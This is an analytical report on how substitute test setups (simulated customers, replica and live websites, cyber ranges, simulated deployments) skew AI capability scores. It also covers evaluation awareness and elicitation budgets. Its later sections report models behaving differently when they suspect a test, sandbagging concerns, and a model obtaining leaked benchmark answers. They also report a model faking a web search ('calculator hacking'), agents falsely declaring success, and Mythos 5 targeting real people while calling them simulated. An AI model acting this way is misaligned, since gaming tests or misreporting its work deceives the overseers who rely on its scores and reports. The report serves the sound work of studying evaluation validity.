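Simulated users are typically less terse and more polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were about twice as likely as people to be polite or ask a question. Simulators used less accusatory language than people and more often suggested another way forward when something went wrong. An agent serving a simulated customer rarely has to work out what information is missing, so it has fewer chances to act on the wrong order.

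The agent also fails for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures might focus on correcting tool calls when the bigger problem was that the agent didn't check what customers meant.

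However, the participants in these experiments were also substitutes for real customers, following instructions about purchases they had never made. A participant can misread which lamp the instructions say to exchange, whereas a customer with the lamp on the table is less likely to get that wrong. Such mistakes would make the agent's success with participants an underestimate of its field performance. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out conversations in which participants had played their role badly. This would have the opposite effect, because a shop can't screen out confusing customers. The +14 points are therefore the error relative to screened role-players, and the error relative to real customers could be larger or smaller.

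The grader adds more uncertainty. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants disagreed with τ-bench on 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures, which they considered successful. They considered a third of the conversations it passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. In some of the failures blamed on customers, the person may have accepted a reasonable alternative that did not match the benchmark's single correct end state.

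Having a language model fill in the customer's survey would not solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by about 18% of the rating scale, but judged task completion slightly more strictly.

### Making simulated customers more realistic

A simulator can produce realistic success rates without behaving realistically. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.081 difference between separate groups of people playing the same customers. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, while the groups of people averaged 87.4 when compared with one another. GPT-4o might therefore be adequate for estimating an average success rate, but it would be a bad choice for finding out how an agent copes with an impatient customer.

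Telling a simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had better results from a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gaps for some of the groups that the simulator had represented worst.

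By contrast, the agent succeeded less often with each of four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. If a simulated customer doesn't request the exchange described in its instructions, the agent will fail a task that it could have completed for a real customer.

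Neither study tested more than one agent with real people, so they cannot show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly or favour agents that do well with articulate customers.

### Cached pages, replicas and live sites

Evaluators of web agents can choose between saved copies of pages, working replicas that they host themselves, and live websites. The usual trade-offs look like this:

| | Cached pages | Self-hosted replica | Live site |
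|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real pages, but only the ones someone saved | Working pages with simplified behaviour, usually for a few sites | Real content and behaviour |
| Repeatability | High | High | Low, because content and access change |
| Control | The evaluator knows the recorded route but can't follow the agent elsewhere | The evaluator can reset the site and inspect its records | The evaluator can do neither |
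| Likely effect on the score | Too low if other valid routes count as failures | Too high if common obstacles are missing | Depends on the tasks and on how the evaluator counts blocked runs |

Mind2Web, a benchmark built from recorded sessions on 137 websites, uses cached pages. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) points out that any departure from the recorded route counts as a failure. An agent that filters hotels by price and then by rating could fail because the person in the recording filtered by rating first. Cached pages can also make a task easier. Mind2Web tests the agent one step at a time, so a wrong click early on does not necessarily leave it on the wrong page, as it would on a working site.

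Replicas allow agents to take other routes, but they lack some features of live websites. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tests agents on self-hosted sites in ten domains, notes that its sites lack changing content, pages that load in stages, personalised recommendations, links to outside services, and behaviour that depends on the user's session. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, add complicated date pickers, endless scrolling and pages embedded in other pages to the list. All of these can cause an agent to make mistakes, so leaving them out will usually raise its score.

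A replica can also lower an agent's score if it works badly. According to *WebHarbor* (2026), a replica may look right but lack the correct logic for searches, accounts or bookings. If a replica hotel site finds only exact matches, an agent that searches for "hotels near the Louvre" may get no results, even though the real site would handle the search easily.

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates self-contained websites and adds obstacles found on real sites: pop-up adverts, cookie notices and network delays. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of its 934 tasks, the most of any model tested. Yuan and colleagues say that clean test sites systematically overstate how robust agents are. That is plausible, but their main experiments don't compare the same agents with and without the added obstacles, so they don't show how large the overstatement is.

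Even an accurate replica represents only one design. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on different eras of web design, with the same data and 231 goals throughout. Agents that relied on screenshots were vulnerable to the design changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single version. If developers train an agent on the same replica that the evaluator uses, its score may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance after the site's next redesign.

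### Why live scores disagree

Benchmarks that use live websites can also give misleading results. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and by early 2025 some developers were reporting success rates near 90%. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler agent on 100 of the tasks. It solved 51% of them by typing a query into Google, opening a result and looking for the answer there, without using the website any further.

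The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The same simple method solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, and Browser Use, whose reported score on WebVoyager was about 90%, completed 30%. The researchers told agents not to use Google and excluded sites with strong protection against bots, so the benchmark tests navigation on sites that agents can access.

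Live tasks also go out of date. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks, 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated recorded solution.

Akkil and colleagues tried to repair WebVoyager itself. They removed tasks that a model could answer from memory or with a simple search, named the site the agent had to use for each task, and replaced fixed dates with dates a set number of days ahead. Operator completed 68.6% of the resulting 535 tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Its success ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, but they published the tasks and the annotation tool so others can check the result.

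All these Operator scores come from live sites, so the differences between them reflect the choice of tasks and the scoring rules, not substitution errors. Operator is an early-2025 agent, so its scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

Small changes to a benchmark's tasks can matter a lot. Browser Use's developers reported a score of 89% after removing 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them only difficult. If Browser Use had attempted and failed all 55, its score would have been about 81%. Another developer changed a request for a five-star recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

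Judging success is harder on live sites because the evaluator can't inspect the site's database. Akkil and colleagues cite disagreement of 20% to 40% between WebVoyager's automatic judges and human reviewers. Xue and colleagues reduced this to about 15% with a judge that selects the most relevant screenshots. Their judge doesn't use the agent's final message, which is sensible because agents can claim success falsely. On mock sites that log every event, Emelyanov and colleagues found that agents declared success far more often than they achieved it, according to the logs.

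Many live tests avoid tasks that would change anything, because a test agent could make real purchases. *ClawBench* (2026) has agents fill in and submit forms on live production sites, but intercepts the last request before it can have an irreversible effect. This tests much more of the task than looking up a price does. It still leaves out the site's response to the final request, so an agent can pass without dealing with a declined card or a room that has just sold out.

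### When the website blocks the agent

A run on a live website can fail because the agent made a mistake or because the site refused to serve it. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) measured how common refusals are by visiting the sites of 555 merchants with two automated programs that identified themselves honestly. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (19%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, of which there were only 35. The merchants were named clients of two payment companies, so the percentages may not apply to websites in general.

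Suppose an agent attempts 100 shopping tasks on live sites. The sites block it on 20, and it completes 56 of the other 80. Its success rate is 56% if blocked runs count as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. With full access, it might have completed none or all of the blocked tasks, so its success rate could have been anywhere from 56% to 76%.

The 56% is the better estimate of field performance if the deployed agent will face the same blocks. It may not face them, because a site that blocks a program on a company's server may allow an agent working in a customer's own browser. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues therefore report access separately for different kinds of visitor. The 70% is more relevant to a claim about the model's ability to use websites, but using it means assuming that the blocked sites would have been about as difficult as the others.

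Published evaluations have not handled CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) in a consistent way. For three of the 11 WebVoyager results that Akkil and colleagues list, the evaluators counted CAPTCHAs as failures. For the other eight, they did not report what they did. *Emergence WebVoyager* allows a person to solve a CAPTCHA for the agent. It also allows the evaluator to repeat a run that failed because of a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an outage, but not one in which the agent made a mistake or crashed. Operator's 68.6% is therefore an estimate of what it could do with a person available to help it get access to sites.

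Some sites are accessible to the agent but lack information it needs to finish the task. In one of de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' cases, an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page lists a nightly rate labelled as including a mandatory charge, but has no information about tax. An agent that stops and reports the problem has arguably done the right thing, but a grader that requires a booking would fail it.

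The full cost of an online purchase may often be hard to determine. The researchers could determine it at only 18 of 330 stores, though they had too little evidence to rank about two-thirds of the stores. A replica shop probably wouldn't reproduce this problem, because a builder who wants one correct answer has to make sure the page states the total.

These studies give good reasons to expect replicas to overestimate success in most cases, but they do not show by how much, because none of them tests the same agent on the same tasks on both a replica and the original site.

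### A practice network without defenders

Evaluators have better reasons to use a substitute when the task is to attack a computer network. They use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people or AI systems can practise attacks without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two, called "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower".

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten. The newer version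 was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

The rise from three to six is by itself weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

The ranges lack the defensive tools that a company might have, and nobody watches the network or responds to the attack. The model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help once it has access to the network. AISI does not claim that the model could do the same to a well-defended company, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes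 that the tests leave that question open.

The missing defenders could make a large difference because the attack has 32 steps. Suppose a model completes the range 60% of the time, and a company's defenders have an independent 5% chance of detecting and stopping it at each step. The attack would then go undetected only 19% of the time, and the model's success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, the success rate would fall only to about 43%. The substitution error therefore depends heavily on how good the defenders are, and a single correction based on one range would not be valid for all networks.

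An evaluator also couldn't get the right answer by counting the actions in the existing transcripts that would have set off an alarm, because the model had no reason to avoid detection in these tests. It might be more careful if detection ended the run, or it might be unable to attack quietly at all. Evaluators would need to test it on a range with working defences to find out.

The model's access to the network is another part of the setup that favours it. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI gave Mythos Preview this access and told it to carry out the attack. The results therefore do not measure how often the model could get into a company's network from outside, or whether it would attack one without being told to.

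AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt probably lowered the score, since Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens might succeed more often against the same undefended network. This would not predictably offset the absence of defenders from the test, because a longer attack also gives defenders more time to notice it.

### Written questions in place of laboratory work

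Evaluators also use written questions as a substitute for laboratory work to test whether a model could help a beginner do biology. A written question can test whether a model can explain why a cell culture died, but not whether a beginner would notice the problem, describe it properly and fix it by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026) included those steps in a randomised trial in which novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5% of the group with models completed the main series, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference well within chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high score on written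 biology questions as a measure of how much a model helps in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about current models, which are more capable than those in the trial.

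## When the model recognises the substitute

A substitute can also change a score because the model notices it. Suppose the refund agent sees that the shop's clock jumps forward by exactly five seconds after every tool call, and concludes that the shop is fake. It might take less care because no real money is at stake, and fail cases it would have handled correctly for a real customer. Or it might take more care because it expects someone to grade the conversation, and pass cases it would have failed in real use. The first reaction lowers the substitution error and the second raises it.

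Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Most researchers study it because a model that behaves well only when watched would look safer in safety tests than it is. Much of the evidence therefore bears only indirectly on capability scores.

### What gives a test away

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of suspicion in models. Environment-driven suspicion comes from unrealistic surroundings, such as a tool reply that looks made up or a user who doesn't behave like a real one. Task-driven suspicion comes from the request itself. For example, the study's tests gave models a chance to sabotage safety research at an AI company, a more sensitive situation than most models encounter in ordinary work.

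Better mock tools can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested only when the environment causes that suspicion. Suspicion caused by the task itself doesn't necessarily distort a score, because the model will be equally suspicious in real use if the tasks there look just as much like tests. For example, a competition maths problem looks like an exam question both in a benchmark and when a student pastes it into a chat window.

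In *Trilemma* (2026), a clock that advanced with each tool call suggested to some agents that their environment was simulated. The paper examines whether agents put honesty, confidentiality or finishing the task first. In its runs with seven open-weight models, 38 of 350 agents (11%) treated the environment as simulated without going on to say that it was a test. About 85% of the sentences showing this were about the clock. Thirty of the 38 agents ran on GLM models, so agents on other models mostly either missed the clue or didn't mention it.

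Whether a substitute looks fake to a person may also be a poor guide to whether a model will recognise it. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots using camera images that were clearly not photographs, but they rarely remarked that the environment was simulated.

An international network of government AI institutes encountered both kinds of suspicion when it tested two agents on fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that all the tools were synthetic, to avoid accidental real-world effects. A mock GitHub search tool didn't support the common "user:" syntax, but agents often used it, as they would have on the real site. On the 156 English tasks, at least two of one agent's runs and five of the other's showed awareness of a simulation. In one run, the agent created a fake identity as instructed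 but described the work as an exercise. The researchers thought this had little to do with the tools.

The network advises making tasks and tools realistic, for instance by matching the syntax of popular platforms. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, says this reduces tool errors and "potentially" the chance that models realise they are in a simulation. The GitHub failures directly support the first benefit. The second benefit is harder to show from this exercise because models showed awareness in so few of the English runs.

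### Real tasks inside an evaluation scaffold

To find out how much suspicion their own environment caused, Souly and colleagues ran real tasks in it:

1. They collected logs of AISI staff using Claude Code for their work.
2. A language model summarised the task in each session.
3. Another language model used the summary to play the user and invent the tool replies, while the model under test did the task in the evaluation scaffold.
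4. The model under test then read a real session and a simulated one in random order, and chose the one more likely to be an evaluation.

Both sets of sessions contain the same kinds of task, so the model shouldn't be able to identify the simulated ones from the task. The scaffold was an extension of Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the environment of another. Souly and colleagues inspected the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and context management.

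The best of the three Claude models tested this way, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the models did worse than chance. When the same scaffold ran the sabotage scenarios, all the models judged them more test-like than real sessions, often because of the high stakes. The remaining suspicion therefore seems to have come mostly from the task.

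Accuracy near 50% may slightly overstate how realistic the scaffold is, though. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model produced its own simulated sessions, so the two sets also differed in writing style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like other models judged it. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Opus 4.5's style may therefore have made its simulated sessions look more authentic than the scaffold alone would have.

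### OpenAI's simulated deployment

OpenAI has tried reusing past conversations to test new models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. They use these replies to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models.

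The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate instance of the model to read each run and classify it as real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone is overseeing it.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
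| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. For the first measure, this means GPT-5.2 classified at most about 14% of the simulated deployments as evaluations.

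The traditional evaluations included capability tests such as SWE-bench and AIME, a mathematics competition. The model recognised them mainly from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". More realistic mock tools would not hide these clues. The model misclassified some real conversations as evaluations, mostly ones where people were testing its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

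Coding agents are harder to simulate, because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues tested simulation on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A language model wrote the tool replies, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one in only 11.6% of pairs.

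The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat or adapt the real replies
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. However, the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against this judge. They also improved the judge's instructions, but a different judge might find flaws that this one missed.

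Low recognition also doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. The behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT included "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Scoring capability with this method would also be difficult, because real conversations rarely come with an answer key.

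### Making simulations harder to recognise

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tests two ways to make Petri's simulations more realistic. The model under test compares pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real. The main measure, the realism win rate, is the share of pairs in which the model finds the simulated transcript more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, the win rate would be 50%.

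The first technique, critique refinement, uses extra computation on each of the simulator's messages and tool replies. The simulator drafts a reply, a copy of the model under test criticises whatever looks fake, and the simulator revises the draft. The copy then picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, the simulator started with four drafts and revised each one twice.

The second technique, DISH, runs the model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex, and intercepts its requests. The model sees the product's own instructions and tool descriptions, but a language model still simulates the tool replies.

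| Model under test | Plain Petri | With critique refinement | Plain Petri, coding tasks | With DISH, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, but every model could still identify most of the simulations. Of the DISH gains, only those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Using both techniques on the coding tasks gave the highest win rate for every model, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

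These win rates partly reflect suspicion caused by the tasks themselves, because the simulated tasks were mostly alignment tests and the real transcripts were ordinary use. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started simulations from the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each one with the original. With either technique alone, the win rate still stayed below 20% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a similar test by Souly and colleagues, the equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 38%. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the studies also used different scaffolds and questions.

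As critique refinement made the simulations more realistic, they drifted away from what the evaluators had meant to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. This drift would matter even more in a capability test, where it could change the difficulty of the task. For example, if the critic finds Mei Davis too helpful, the simulator might make her forget her order number, which is more realistic but also makes her case harder. Because each model criticises its own simulation, two models might end up with tasks of different difficulty, which would make their scores hard to compare.

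### Does recognition invalidate a capability score?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Models recognise capability tests.
2. Recognition changes how much effort or caution they apply.
3. That change affects whether they succeed.

If all three are true, a score from a recognisable test may not reflect field performance.

#### Whether models notice

Good evidence supports the first premise, for capability tests as well as safety tests. It includes OpenAI's results for SWE-bench and AIME, and a study in which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had 12 models judge transcripts from 13 benchmarks and from real use. The chance that a model rated a random benchmark transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript was between 76% and 89%. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

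These experiments asked the models directly, so they show what models can recognise, but not how often they do so unprompted during a task. The absence of spontaneous remarks is also weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between benchmark prompts and real chats. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness.

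Internal differences don't prove that a model has recognised the substitute. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites Devbunova's finding that standard methods for detecting awareness inside a model mainly pick up the format of the prompt. A model can register that a question is multiple-choice without inferring whether a user or an evaluator is asking it. Heidari and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by deriving their measure from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a user or an evaluator.

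#### Whether noticing changes effort or caution

Most of the evidence for the second premise concerns safety behaviour. In one experiment described in FAR.AI's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from a model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such thoughts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, which can have other causes. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research withdrew its earlier view that a correlation between awareness and honest behaviour was clear evidence that one caused the other.

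Recognising a test can also have the opposite effect. According to *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, altering the internal activity of the open model QwQ to make it more aware of tests raised its compliance with harmful requests from 36.2% to 56.3%. Other results suggest little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of test awareness barely changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it still poured the liquid.

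METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted by Ivanov, describes an experiment that bears more directly on capability. METR planted fake labels in some tasks, and the model refused more often when a task was labelled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or as one where refusal was the desired behaviour. A refused task counts as a failure, so these refusals would lower a capability score. But an explicit label is a much stronger hint than a slightly odd tool reply, and the label about refusal was close to an instruction.

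There is less evidence that models reduce their effort when they recognise a substitute. Evaluators worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that sandbagging was unlikely. This is reassuring only about GPT-5, and only if its written reasoning reflected what it was doing.

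#### Whether the change alters success

A change in behaviour doesn't always affect success. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a function expects) to its Python code only during evaluations. The hints normally don't affect whether the code works, so a test that only runs the code would give about the same score with or without them.

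In the clearest case of recognition affecting a capability score, the score went up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model worked out that a difficult question came from BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and obtained the benchmark's answers. Anthropic later corrected one of the model's BrowseComp scores from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 solutions the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked answers blocked, the model still got eight right, so the correction amounts to three questions out of 1,266. The model may have come across some of the leaked answers without recognising the test.

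The evidence so far doesn't justify rejecting a capability score just because the model could recognise the test. The size of the error depends on three quantities:

error from recognition = (share of test runs with suspicion − share of field runs with suspicion) × change in success rate due to suspicion

Suppose the refund agent suspects a test in 90% of mock cases and 5% of real ones, and suspicion raises its success rate by 4 points because it checks its work more carefully. The mock score would be 3.4 points too high. If suspicion had no effect on success, the error would be zero however obvious the test was. The studies above estimate how often models can recognise tests, but they provide hardly any estimates of how much suspicion changes success on ordinary tasks. The risk is probably greatest in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a suspicious model has a reason to refuse.

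Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that during an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 targeted real people while wrongly stating that they were simulated. The paper notes that Anthropic had described similar faulty reasoning in an earlier incident of its own, and that some models claim to be in a simulation even in deployment.

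## Whether substitute setups give a lower bound on capability

Evaluators often treat a capability score as a lower bound, assuming that the system can do at least this well and probably better with more effort. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what simple methods of using more compute can achieve. In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR instead treats benchmark scores as rough upper bounds on real-world capability, because agents rarely do as well in the real world as on benchmarks. Both can be right, because a system could score higher on the same tests with more effort and still do worse under real conditions.

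The argument for a floor usually runs like this:

1. Evaluators use simple scaffolds and limited budgets.
2. Other people will build better scaffolds and spend more.
3. A better setup only adds to performance.
4. The measured score is therefore a floor under what the system will achieve in use.

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the test is also at least as hard as the real task.

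### How much better elicitation adds

Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into prompts, scaffolds, tools and budgets to get the best performance from a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early case that the gains can be large in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training for these techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

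These results support the second premise, since many people can afford such improvements. But Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, learning to use a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic.

METR (2024) measured the gains from further training and from better scaffolding on 195 tasks. With the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of them, and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and updated in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. An evaluator who tests a released model usually already has the larger gain, because the developer has done the training.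 The models are old, though, and METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

More recent evidence is mostly about token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a leading model has an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it has the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI.

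McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones, and averaged the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
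| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from 12 tasks and has a margin of ±11.0 points, almost as large as the gain. On the software benchmarks, the gain depends heavily on the starting token budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but the table shows little gain because some published evaluations already allow more than that. The first premise is therefore true of some tests and not others. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest benefit beyond 5 million.

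Sources also disagree about how far these gains continue. Most models were still improving on AISI's cyber tasks at the largest budgets tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period it examined. AISI found that performance also levels off on HealthBench, and suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

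### Changes that lower the score

The third premise is false as a general rule. In METR's 2024 experiment, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's most basic agent with the same model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, but under an hour in METR's preliminary tests with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The tasks were not exactly the same, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working. Still, a company that planned to deploy the model in Codex would have no reason to treat METR's figure as a lower bound.

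Even new testing software can lower some scores. In January 2026, METR compared five models on the same tasks in Vivaria, its older software, and in Inspect, which AISI developed. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On METR's newer set of tasks, o3's results were almost identical (116 and 119 minutes), so the difference was probably specific to the older tasks.

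A defender of the argument could correctly reply that a new scaffold never lowers the best achievable score, because people can keep using the old one if it is better. But this assumes they can tell which scaffold is better for their own tasks. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on 50 tasks, and each scaffold has a 40% chance of success on every task. The best of the ten will score about 51% on average by luck alone, but will average only 40% on new tasks.

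In an extreme example from its report, METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that does as well on each task as whichever real agent did best on it. The result was about 10 hours, but METR doubts that anyone could build such an agent if it had only one attempt at each task.

Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks creates a similar problem, because the scaffold might include advice that helps with those tasks but misleads the model on others. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* acknowledges that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its checklist calls for an appropriate baseline, checks for leaked test data, and reports of techniques that didn't help.

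Some scoring methods prevent extra effort from lowering a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and scored the model on its best one, so their curves of success against tokens could only rise or stay flat. But a person with a medical question needs a single answer and may not know which of several is best. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

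In half the runs, the researchers also told the model how each submission had scored. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A programmer can often provide similar feedback by running tests, but someone with an open research question has no answer key. A score obtained with feedback could easily overstate how well the model would do for that person.

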